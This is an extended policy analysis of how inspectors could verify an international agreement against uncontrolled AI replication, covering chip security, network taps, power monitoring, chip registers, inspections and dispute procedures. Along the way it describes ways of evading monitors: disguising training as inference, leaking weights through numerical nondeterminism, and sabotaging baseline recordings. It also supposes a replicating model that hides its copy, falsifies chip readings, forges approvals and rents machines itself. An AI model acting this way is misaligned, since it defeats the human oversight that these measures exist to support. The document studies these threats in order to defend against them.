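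"Confidential computing" can protect the owner's secrets. A chip processes encrypted data from several parties and releases only a result they have agreed on. Inspectors could supply secret test questions, the company could supply its secret model, and the chip would release only "pass" or "fail". Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated checks of this kind, using code that each side could inspect. Confidential computing could also show that the company uses the same model that took a replication test. The chip would sign a fingerprint of the weights during the test and again during ordinary work, and the two fingerprints would have to match.

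All this depends on the chip's security, and the record so far is poor. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security components in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this type, including both its own and those of its competitor AMD. Engineers can often repair software remotely, but they can't repair a flaw in the silicon that way. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

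China and the United States would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country. Inspectors could take randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the design under an electron microscope, but this is slow, destroys the chips, and requires the designer to publish the design first. Chip-based verification may eventually be the most precise method, but it is a poor choice for an agreement that has to start soon.

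### Reading the traffic between machines

Inspectors can avoid trusting the AI chips by using network taps, separate devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but chips exchange data so fast that a tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in about a second. Manufacturers would also have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to make room for the taps. Taps between servers, or where the data centre connects to the outside world, are easier to install but reveal less.

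In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a device they designed, which all data entering or leaving the data centre would pass through. For each batch of data, the device calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching data in a sealed facility, where a computer repeats the work and compares the results. The company cannot substitute a more innocent-looking record afterwards, because its hash would not match.

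The design also addresses concerns that the device might leak secrets or let the company smuggle information out. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can confirm that they get only hashes. The device uses random numbers, which both sides help generate, to overwrite the parts of each data packet that could hide a message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message.

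One leak is hard to close because repeating a model's work doesn't always give exactly the same result, and a cheat can hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in the difference. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of model weights in under three days. Making the work exactly repeatable would fix this. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has already published software that does so for a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed.

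Nobody has yet built the complete device. Its designers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration, which is a small effort by the standards of arms control. Cankaya also reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version of the wider system. The company would declare its work, and inspectors would check the declaration with add-on devices and a separate group of computers that can release very little information.

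### Repeating a sample of the work

In the remaining technical layer, inspectors use sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, and rerun samples of the declared work to check whether it is genuine.

During training, a company regularly saves the model's weights. Inspectors can pick two neighbouring saved versions at random, repeat the training between them with the declared data, and see whether they get the same weights. To check inference, inspectors can regenerate a sample of the model's replies. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers who want to know whether a cloud company did the work they paid for. That check allows for small numerical differences, because some chips round numbers differently.

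Inspectors need computers that neither side can tamper with. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, and simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. The verified data centre would take time to build, but it could serve many agreements.

A company can try to fake the records. It might join the first half of one training run to the second half of another. A random sample would probably miss the join, because everything else would be genuine. The company might also submit "training" software that overwrites the weights with numbers prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest quick tests on every segment to catch the first trick, and closer checks of the software to catch the second. Researchers have done few experiments on such defences, and somebody may still find a way past all of them.

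### Adding up the chip-hours

Repeating declared work does not reveal work that the company left out, so inspectors compare the chips' total working time with the time the declared work should have taken.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, and power meters indicate that all of them ran for a 30-day month. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours. The company declares 9 × 10^24 operations, and the repeated samples support this figure. At full speed, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, but real work is slower. If the inspectors assume 40 percent of full speed, the declared work should have taken

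9 × 10^24 ÷ (0.4 × 3.6 × 10^18) = 6.25 million chip-hours.

The other 950,000 chip-hours are unexplained. They equal about 1,300 chips working all month, enough to run 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. But if the chips worked at 35 percent of full speed, the declared work took 7.14 million chip-hours and almost none are unexplained. An error of five percentage points in the estimated efficiency can therefore make an honest company look suspicious or hide 100 copies. Such errors are likely, because Baker and colleagues report that efficiency varies from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the task, hardware and software.

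*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and derives an upper limit on the hidden computation consistent with a power record. Such a limit is more useful to inspectors than a best guess, provided it is low enough to rule out something dangerous.

### What sensors detected in 2026

Several trials this year tested whether a sensor can also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. They recorded the chip running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of current measurements, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

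The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time without having seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. This disguise changes a small set of added parameters and hides the brief updates among long stretches of ordinary inference. When they added a rule that looks for the dip in power during an update, detection rose to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

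*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a cheaper method that uses the chip's own readings, such as power and temperature. The method needs no new hardware and reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, although detection fell to 43 percent against the most effective disguise. The bigger problem is that the readings pass through software the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could replay earlier readings while the chip does something else.

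Inspectors will not always know which tricks to expect, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In a trial published in late November, this caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, but the method needs testing on a much larger scale.

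Kimpson also found an easy way to sabotage the system. The inspectors have to record the permitted work on the company's own chips, and the company could secretly train a model during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of later training. The monitor also raised no alarm on ordinary work, so the sabotage went unnoticed. Inspectors can guard against some sabotage by occasionally running a known piece of training to see whether the alarm goes off, but the monitor still passed that test after this trick, so someone the inspectors trust has to watch the original recording.

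*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is more doubtful about using electricity consumption to identify what chips are doing when a whole state is trying to cheat. It favours slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but an external link that can carry little more than text. This would make large training runs impractical, but it would not stop a copy already running inside the group, because the copy mostly needs to send and receive text.

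### Staff, interviews and spies

Large AI projects involve many people, and some of them may report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knows of a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 95 percent when 300 people know and about 5 percent when only five know. A state that chooses five loyal people and watches them closely can lower that chance further.

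An agreement could make reporting easier by requiring companies to send staff regularly to a nearby office that the inspectors control, so that a visit does not mark anyone out as a whistleblower. Staff could compare the company's declaration with what they know. An electrician, for example, might notice that it leaves out a room full of servers. The parties can protect trade secrets by agreeing in advance which subjects staff may discuss. None of this needs new technology, so it could begin soon after an agreement takes effect.

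Interviews can reveal hidden computing even when employees had no intention of reporting it. Inspectors would ask several employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. A small, well-rehearsed group could still lie successfully. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments would probably abuse them. That advice seems sensible, since an authoritarian government would use a reliable lie detector for many other purposes.

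National intelligence agencies already intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the other state's consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may withhold its evidence to protect an informant. Smaller states would then have to decide whether to believe the United States or China about the other's conduct.

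AI may weaken all three of these layers. If AI agents do more of the engineering, fewer people need to know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest training the agents to report violations. This has a flaw in the case of uncontrolled replication, because the agent that should report the copying may be the same model as the one doing it.

### Finding what nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because the chips pass through a few companies and a secret group of chips may be spread over many buildings. With a chip register, inspectors can check a random sample of entries by asking the owners to produce the chips.

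Suppose owners have secretly diverted 1 percent of the registered chips. Each random check then has a 99 percent chance of picking a chip that is still in place. The chance that 300 checks find at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

The result hardly depends on how many chips are in the register, so random checks can find large diversions with little effort. The inspectors have to choose the serial numbers themselves, at short notice, and the chips need identities that are hard to fake.

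To detect replication, inspectors need to look for diversions much smaller than 1 percent. In a register of a million chips, 1 percent is 10,000, but a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits fits on 13 chips. If only 13 chips are missing, 300 checks have a 0.4 percent chance of finding that one is gone, and inspectors would need more than 200,000 checks for a 95 percent chance.

Registers also leave out chips that their owners never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI to estimate how many there might be. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips could run about 77,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Most of these chips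 probably belong to ordinary businesses, but nobody can say which ones.

Satellites can find some hidden sites because chips give off heat, and large cooling systems are hard to disguise. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from the air but missed all four of the smaller ones. The table shows why, and its last row extends their figures to a single copy of the trillion-parameter model.

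| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Can a satellite find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of this size | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Seldom |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No |
| 13 | 13 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning in a room | No |

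These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Electricity records, like satellites, can miss small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips.

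A state could hide AI chips under the sea. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that heat would seldom reveal such a site once it was running. Its construction would be easier to notice, because only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague et al. consider a site underground or disguised as a factory more likely than one under the sea.

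Their main objection to underwater sites is that large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, training was interrupted about every three hours. This objection is weaker for a site that runs copies of a finished model, because one copy can fail without stopping the others. In Microsoft's two-year trial off Orkney, fewer than 1 percent of the underwater servers failed. Still, few governments would build an underwater site to host a model that nobody controls.

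Better monitoring of known data centres does not solve the problem of hidden ones. The design in Cankaya's online draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, does not cover data centres that inspectors do not know about. Cankaya expects the solution for these to be more political than technical.

### How far the layers add up

Several unreliable checks can be reliable together. If each of the six layers misses half of all violations and they fail independently, the chance that all six miss the same violation is

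0.5^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.

In practice, the six layers will not fail independently. A small, loyal team in a secret building could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the informants at once, and the building would have no taps or meters. If one violation in ten exploited a weakness that all six layers share, the chance of missing a violation would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.016, or about 11 percent, seven times the earlier figure of 1.6 percent.

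Baker and colleagues, however, rightly point out that anyone who sabotages a chip or a meter needs accomplices, and each of them may talk. One layer can therefore help another to work, which the simple calculation leaves out.

The size of the violation matters more than either effect. A layer that catches half of all secret training runs may have almost no chance of catching a copy running on 13 chips. If each layer misses 99 percent of such copies, six independent layers together still miss 94 percent. A government should therefore be wary of any claim that an agreement has six layers of protection unless somebody has tested those layers on violations of the size it fears.

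### An unauthorised copy in a monitored data centre

These methods are most useful for detecting replication when the copy runs in a data centre that inspectors already monitor. If the replication is accidental, the company is probably not trying to deceive anyone, so it will let inspectors record its ordinary work accurately, and its staff will not have rehearsed a false story. But whistleblowers and interviewees can report only what they know, and perhaps nobody at the company knows about the copy.

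The model itself may be hiding the copy. If it has gained control of the company's software, it could falsify the chips' own readings, as a dishonest owner could. Meters and taps on separate hardware are therefore useful even at a company everyone trusts.

A copy is easiest to find if it starts running on idle chips, because they would draw more power when the company's schedule shows they should be idle. Inspectors need that schedule because a copy runs inference, which Kimpson's monitor classifies as permitted work.

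A copy is harder to find if it shares chips and loaded weights with paying customers, because it can hide its own requests among thousands of legitimate ones. The number of chip-hours would look normal. If inspectors reran one of the copy's requests, the reply would match the original, because the approved model did produce it. Rerunning a request can confirm which model wrote the reply, but not whether an authorised person asked for it.

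Declarations for a replication agreement should therefore identify the customer or employee who approved each job and state the maximum number of copies. Existing designs mostly leave this information out. With it, inspectors could pick replies at random and ask the company to trace each one to a real person.

Tracing random replies could work quite well. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, a copy that keeps 13 chips busy produces about 0.0065 percent of the output. If inspectors trace 3,200 random replies a day, they have a 19 percent chance of picking at least one of the copy's replies on the first day and about a 95 percent chance within two weeks. This assumes that the copy sends out as much text per chip as the other work does and cannot forge an approval. If it sends out little text, taps on the outside connection will record almost none of its activity, and inspectors will also need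 taps inside the data centre.

Chip security could also stop some copies from starting. The company could encrypt its weights so that only registered chips can decrypt them, which would make a stolen file useless on any other machine. Baker and colleagues mention this as a way to contain a frontier model even when only a few chips are involved. It would be the best protection on this list if the chips were secure enough, but it cannot help with weights that are already public.

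### A few rented chips or a television box

Outside a monitored data centre, the same methods reveal very little. A copy that rents 13 chips looks like a paying customer doing inference, which is the use the cloud company would declare. At a site with 10,000 chips, it uses 0.13 percent of capacity, far less than the likely error in any count of chip-hours. Only checks on the customer are likely to raise suspicion.

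If the copy rents computing power from a small provider, there may be no declaration to check. Scher and Thiergart would exclude sites too small for a large training run so that inspectors can concentrate on the others. This saves a lot of work under an agreement about training, although they acknowledge that the case for the exclusion is weaker if training is spread across many sites. Under an agreement about replication, the same exclusion would exempt many of the places where a copy could run.

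Including small sites would be expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Even 100 kilowatts can power about 100 H100s, several times what the copy needs. Inspectors could visit a random selection of small sites, but they could not install taps and meters in all of them.

Household devices are outside the system, and a television box uses so little electricity that no power company would notice a change. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violation spread over thousands of consumer devices would undermine the technical layers. They expect whistleblowers and interviews to remain useful, because such a large network would probably need many accomplices. That may be true of a state that secretly trains a model on borrowed computers, but a worm needs no accomplices, and the owners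 of infected television boxes cannot report an infection they don't know about.

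## Inspecting across borders and settling disputes

Meters, network taps and interviews help only if governments let foreign inspectors use them. Someone must also decide what an odd reading means and what happens to a state that refuses to explain it. Governments have dealt with the same problems in nuclear, chemical and biological arms control, with mixed results.

### What earlier inspectors found and missed

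Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site, but the inspectors looked only where Iraq had declared material. In 1997 the agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of uranium.

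Inspectors did better in North Korea, where they caught a false declaration, but nobody could agree on a penalty that worked. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA chemists could tell from samples that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

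By 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, totalling more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet its air force used sarin again in 2017.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. AI companies could raise the same two objections to inspections.

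*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is largely in private hands. Hatz replies that learning which nuclear policies would fail for AI is still useful.

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical traces such as uranium particles, which stay in a building's dust for years, so an inspector who arrives late can still find them. But an operator can delete a copy of an AI model in seconds. Software inspectors therefore depend on records that somebody was keeping before the visit, such as fingerprints of network traffic, and on a rule against destroying those records.

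### Who may enter a data centre

Several governments may have an interest in one data centre. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents the machines to a customer in China. Malaysia controls the territory, but the machines are American and the data is Chinese. The simplest rule would require the state where the building stands to give inspectors access. That state could make access a condition of the data centre's operating permit, and the cloud company could then include it in its contracts so that no customer could object later.

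National laws can weaken such a right. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but a law Congress passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. If an owner objects, the government needs a warrant. A replication agreement should require each state to pass its access law, and show it to the other states, before the state receives any of the agreement's benefits.

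Governments also want to choose who inspects them. IAEA members may reject individual inspectors, which keeps out some spies but can also delay a visit. It would be better to settle objections when the agency draws up its list of inspectors, months before any visit.

Export rules can also obstruct inspections. The June 2026 order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Under an order like that, a foreign inspector could not legally run a replication test on the models, so the agreement would need an exemption for inspectors.

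### Protecting secrets

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced the inspecting body that December.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through "managed access". The inspected state may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off screens and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. In a data centre, the company could hide the wiring and the layout of its machines but let inspectors pick serial numbers to examine.

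Inspectors looking for uncontrolled replication need to know how many copies are running, who approved them and what has left the facility, but they don't need to see the weights, the training methods or most customer text. An agreement limited to replication is therefore easier to verify without exposing secrets than one that covers all dangerous research.

### Accepting devices built by a rival

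Chinese officials will suspect that an American monitoring device sends secrets to Washington, and American inspectors will suspect that a Chinese device always reports compliance. To address both concerns, the two states could design the device together and take apart a sample from each batch, as inspectors could with chips.

If one state builds 50 devices and secretly alters 5, the other state has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one altered device by dismantling 10 at random. If the builder altered only one, the chance is 20 percent. The parties should therefore also draw lots for where each device goes, so that the builder cannot choose to send an altered one to the building it most wants to spy on.

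Alternatively, each side could put its own device on the same cable. Neither would have to trust the other's device, and if the two readings differed, the sides would ask why. Two devices cost twice as much as one, but they are cheap compared with the chips they monitor.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988. Each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments, and two years later they ratified a treaty limiting the size of such tests. Hatz also describes Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Chinese and American engineers could begin with one rented server running a public model, where neither side would risk much.

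### Military systems

A military exemption would be hard to keep narrow, because the same companies serve civilian and military customers. CFR mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. If the exemption covered every building used for such work, governments could use it to shield much of the industry.

The record of inspecting military sites is discouraging. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological facilities. They visited some civilian sites, but the process broke down over access to military ones.

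Inspectors can sometimes do their job without entering a site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they checked only vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors could likewise monitor a military data centre's connection to the outside world without going inside. This suits replication fairly well, because a copy that stays inside is mainly the host's problem. But a disk with a model's weights is much easier to smuggle out than a missile, because it fits in a pocket. Outgoing traffic is also what a military cyber command most wants to hide.

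At military sites, states would probably accept only a meter that records how much data leaves and a signed declaration from their own military inspectors, which is weak verification. The agreement can still forbid armed forces to release a system they cannot stop. Even if nobody can check this in advance, the ban leaves a state with no legal excuse when its worm spreads abroad. States should also have to declare their military sites beforehand, so that they cannot reclassify a civilian data centre as military once inspectors ask about it.

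### What to do with 120 false alarms

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites every month, and each check has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm at a site where nothing is wrong. The expected number of false alarms a year is

1,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 120.

Suppose also that five sites a year run an unauthorised copy and that the checks catch four of them. Inspectors then receive 124 alarms, of which about 3 percent are genuine, so an alarm is a good reason to question a site but weak grounds for accusing it.

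About eleven inspectors could handle all the alarms if each alarm took four of them a week. Getting governments to accept the inspections would be harder, because a country with half the sites would face more than one false alarm a week. Few governments would tolerate sixty visits a year over faulty meters. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side at most 18 inspections a year.

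If the false alarms are due to chance, repeating the check would reduce 120 of them to about one. But a badly calibrated meter will be wrong the second time too, so inspectors need a different kind of evidence.

For example, an alarm goes off at the data centre in Malaysia because 13 chips have drawn full power for two nights although the company's schedule lists them as idle. The cause could be a faulty meter, a test an engineer forgot to record, a customer missing from the schedule, a secret project or an unauthorised copy. The company finds that a customer with a three-day-old account is running an open-weight model and sending out very little text. This could be an unauthorised copy or a start-up trying out its software.

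Suppose, using invented figures, that such an account turns up in 60 percent of genuine cases and 10 percent of false alarms. Of the year's 124 alarms, about 2.4 genuine ones and 12 false ones would fit this description, so the chance of a real copy is now 17 percent. The company then calls the customer and reaches no one. If that happens in 90 percent of genuine cases and 20 percent of false alarms, the chance rises to 47 percent. That is high enough to justify freezing the account and sending inspectors, but not punishing Malaysia, which may have done nothing wrong even if the copy is real.

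An agreement could turn this into a fixed procedure. The time limits here are illustrative.

| Step | What starts it | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Any alarm | Inspectors | 1 day |
| Query | The alarm survives the recheck | The host state answers and preserves all records | 2 days |
| Visit | The answer is missing or unconvincing | Inspectors, with managed access | Entry within 1 day |
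| Finding | The visit ends, or the state refuses it | A technical panel that did not carry out the visit | 2 weeks |
| Repair | The panel finds negligence | The host state | 30 days |
| Sanction | The state refuses access or does not repair the fault | The other parties | Automatic unless they vote against it |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections are too slow to copy exactly. The host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, which is long enough to delete a file. But the convention's voting rule is useful. The OPCW's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of a state's request, so the inspection goes ahead if members cannot agree.

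The panel should be able to return a verdict of "unresolved" so that it doesn't have to find a state innocent or guilty when the evidence is inconclusive. But refusing to admit inspectors should itself be a breach, because otherwise a state with something to hide would always do better by refusing.

A country that acts alone on ambiguous evidence can make serious mistakes. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to biological weapons. The American accusation in 1998 was actually about an ingredient of nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and the evidence looked weak once outsiders examined it. Inspectors inside the plant could have tested the claim before the strike.

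Sanctions have usually been slow. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria in 2017, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking sanctions with a "snapback" rule, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

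Chip exports could follow the same rule, with a violator's import licences lapsing unless the other parties vote to renew them. This would hurt most countries badly, but it would have little effect on the United States, and it would hurt China much less than it would hurt states that make no chips. The main sanction against either of these two countries is that the other might stop complying too.

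### Working out whose copy it is

Suppose inspectors visiting the Malaysian data centre find something worse, an unpublished model belonging to an American company. The model may have escaped, or a criminal may have stolen it. A government may have stolen it and rented machines abroad to hide the theft. Somebody may even have planted it to embarrass the United States.

Inspectors would first have to identify which model had been copied. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said they had arrived on second-hand equipment. Two years later, a comparison with parts from Pakistan largely supported this explanation, but the comparison was possible only because Pakistan had provided the parts. AI inspectors would similarly need developers to deposit fingerprints of their unpublished models. Identifying an open-weight model would barely help inspectors determine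 who started the copy, because anyone could have downloaded the model.

Attackers can also leave false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Investigators should therefore give little weight to anything the attacker could have typed, including language, names and programming style. Payment records and data-centre door logs are harder to forge, though a capable model may be able to forge both.

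The best remedy is to separate stopping the copy from assigning blame, which a different team can do later. Malaysia would have the same duty to switch off the machines whoever started the copy, and hosting it would not in itself be a breach, just as under due diligence. The OPCW originally established only whether somebody had used chemical weapons. In 2018 its members also allowed it to identify who had used them, and it set up a separate team to do this.

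Sometimes no state will have launched the copy. An amateur may have done so, or the system may have rented the machines itself with money it earned. Each government involved would then have to answer only for its own precautions.

### Four designs for the inspecting body

People have proposed several kinds of organisation that could do this work. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. The other proposals would leave development with today's companies.

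| Design | Who would inspect | What they would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| UN institution | International staff | Sites in all member states |
| Coalition led by the United States and China | Joint teams from the members | Mostly American and Chinese companies at first |
| Exclusive joint laboratory | Members, checking one another | One laboratory, plus cloud companies everywhere |
| Linked national institutes | Outside auditors based in companies | Companies that agree, or whose governments require it |

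A UN institution would have the widest legitimacy, and it would give small countries a say over a danger that could reach their own networks. The leaders' September call, published on the Finnish president's website, asks states to build on existing international mechanisms and remains open for other leaders to endorse.

A central body would probably also be slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a large tariff cut in eight months, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a central body must either restrict its membership to have strict rules or weaken the rules to attract members. A single body is also easier to lobby, and its failure could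 discredit later attempts.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), President Trump rejects global governance, so American membership looks unlikely for now. A UN body would also have trouble covering Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, because Taiwan cannot join. The IAEA offers a workable precedent. It inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a separate arrangement that includes the United States.

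On 21 September, OpenAI asked the US government to lead a coalition of countries in coordinating AI standards, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. It wanted Washington to use existing organisations such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raises the question of whether Beijing would trust standards set that way. Nine days before that request, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described a more balanced arrangement. He thought it would be a wonderful accomplishment if just the United States and China agreed on some shared standards and testing, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*.

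A balanced agreement has better prospects. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international organisation control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

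China reacted in a similar way this September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development. The essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents these chip demands as part of the reason China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay. A coalition of two equals would avoid some of this suspicion, but it could deadlock whenever one accused the other. Inspectors from countries such as Singapore or Kenya could chair its technical panel and break ties.

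The MAGIC plan would simplify inspection by allowing only one shared laboratory to train models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors elsewhere would not have to judge why a company was training a model that large, because any such training would be illegal. Member states would ban it, order cloud companies to block it, and check one another's enforcement. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, with its computers isolated from the internet, and all members would share the benefits of its work.

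Like other bans on training, MAGIC would not stop existing models from replicating. The single laboratory would also be an exceptionally attractive target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States kept the purpose of the wartime Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it. But spies from the Soviet Union, its most important rival, penetrated the project, as Hatz's review recounts. The plan does not address whether it is politically feasible, and no government seems close to giving up its AI companies.

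Linked national institutes could start soonest, and part of the system already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that every frontier company permanently give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

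Anthropic committed to this immediately. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes evaluators who have desks and access badges and may publish their main findings, including what access they did or didn't get, without the company's editorial control. Altman and Elon Musk expressed support within hours. The evaluators had begun work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes that future legislation include them.

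Evaluators inside a company could look for unexplained copies on its own chips. But these evaluators are guests of an American company, not treaty inspectors, and the company can revoke their access unless a law prevents it. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a special safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is leading the commercial race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Even independent auditors may struggle because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

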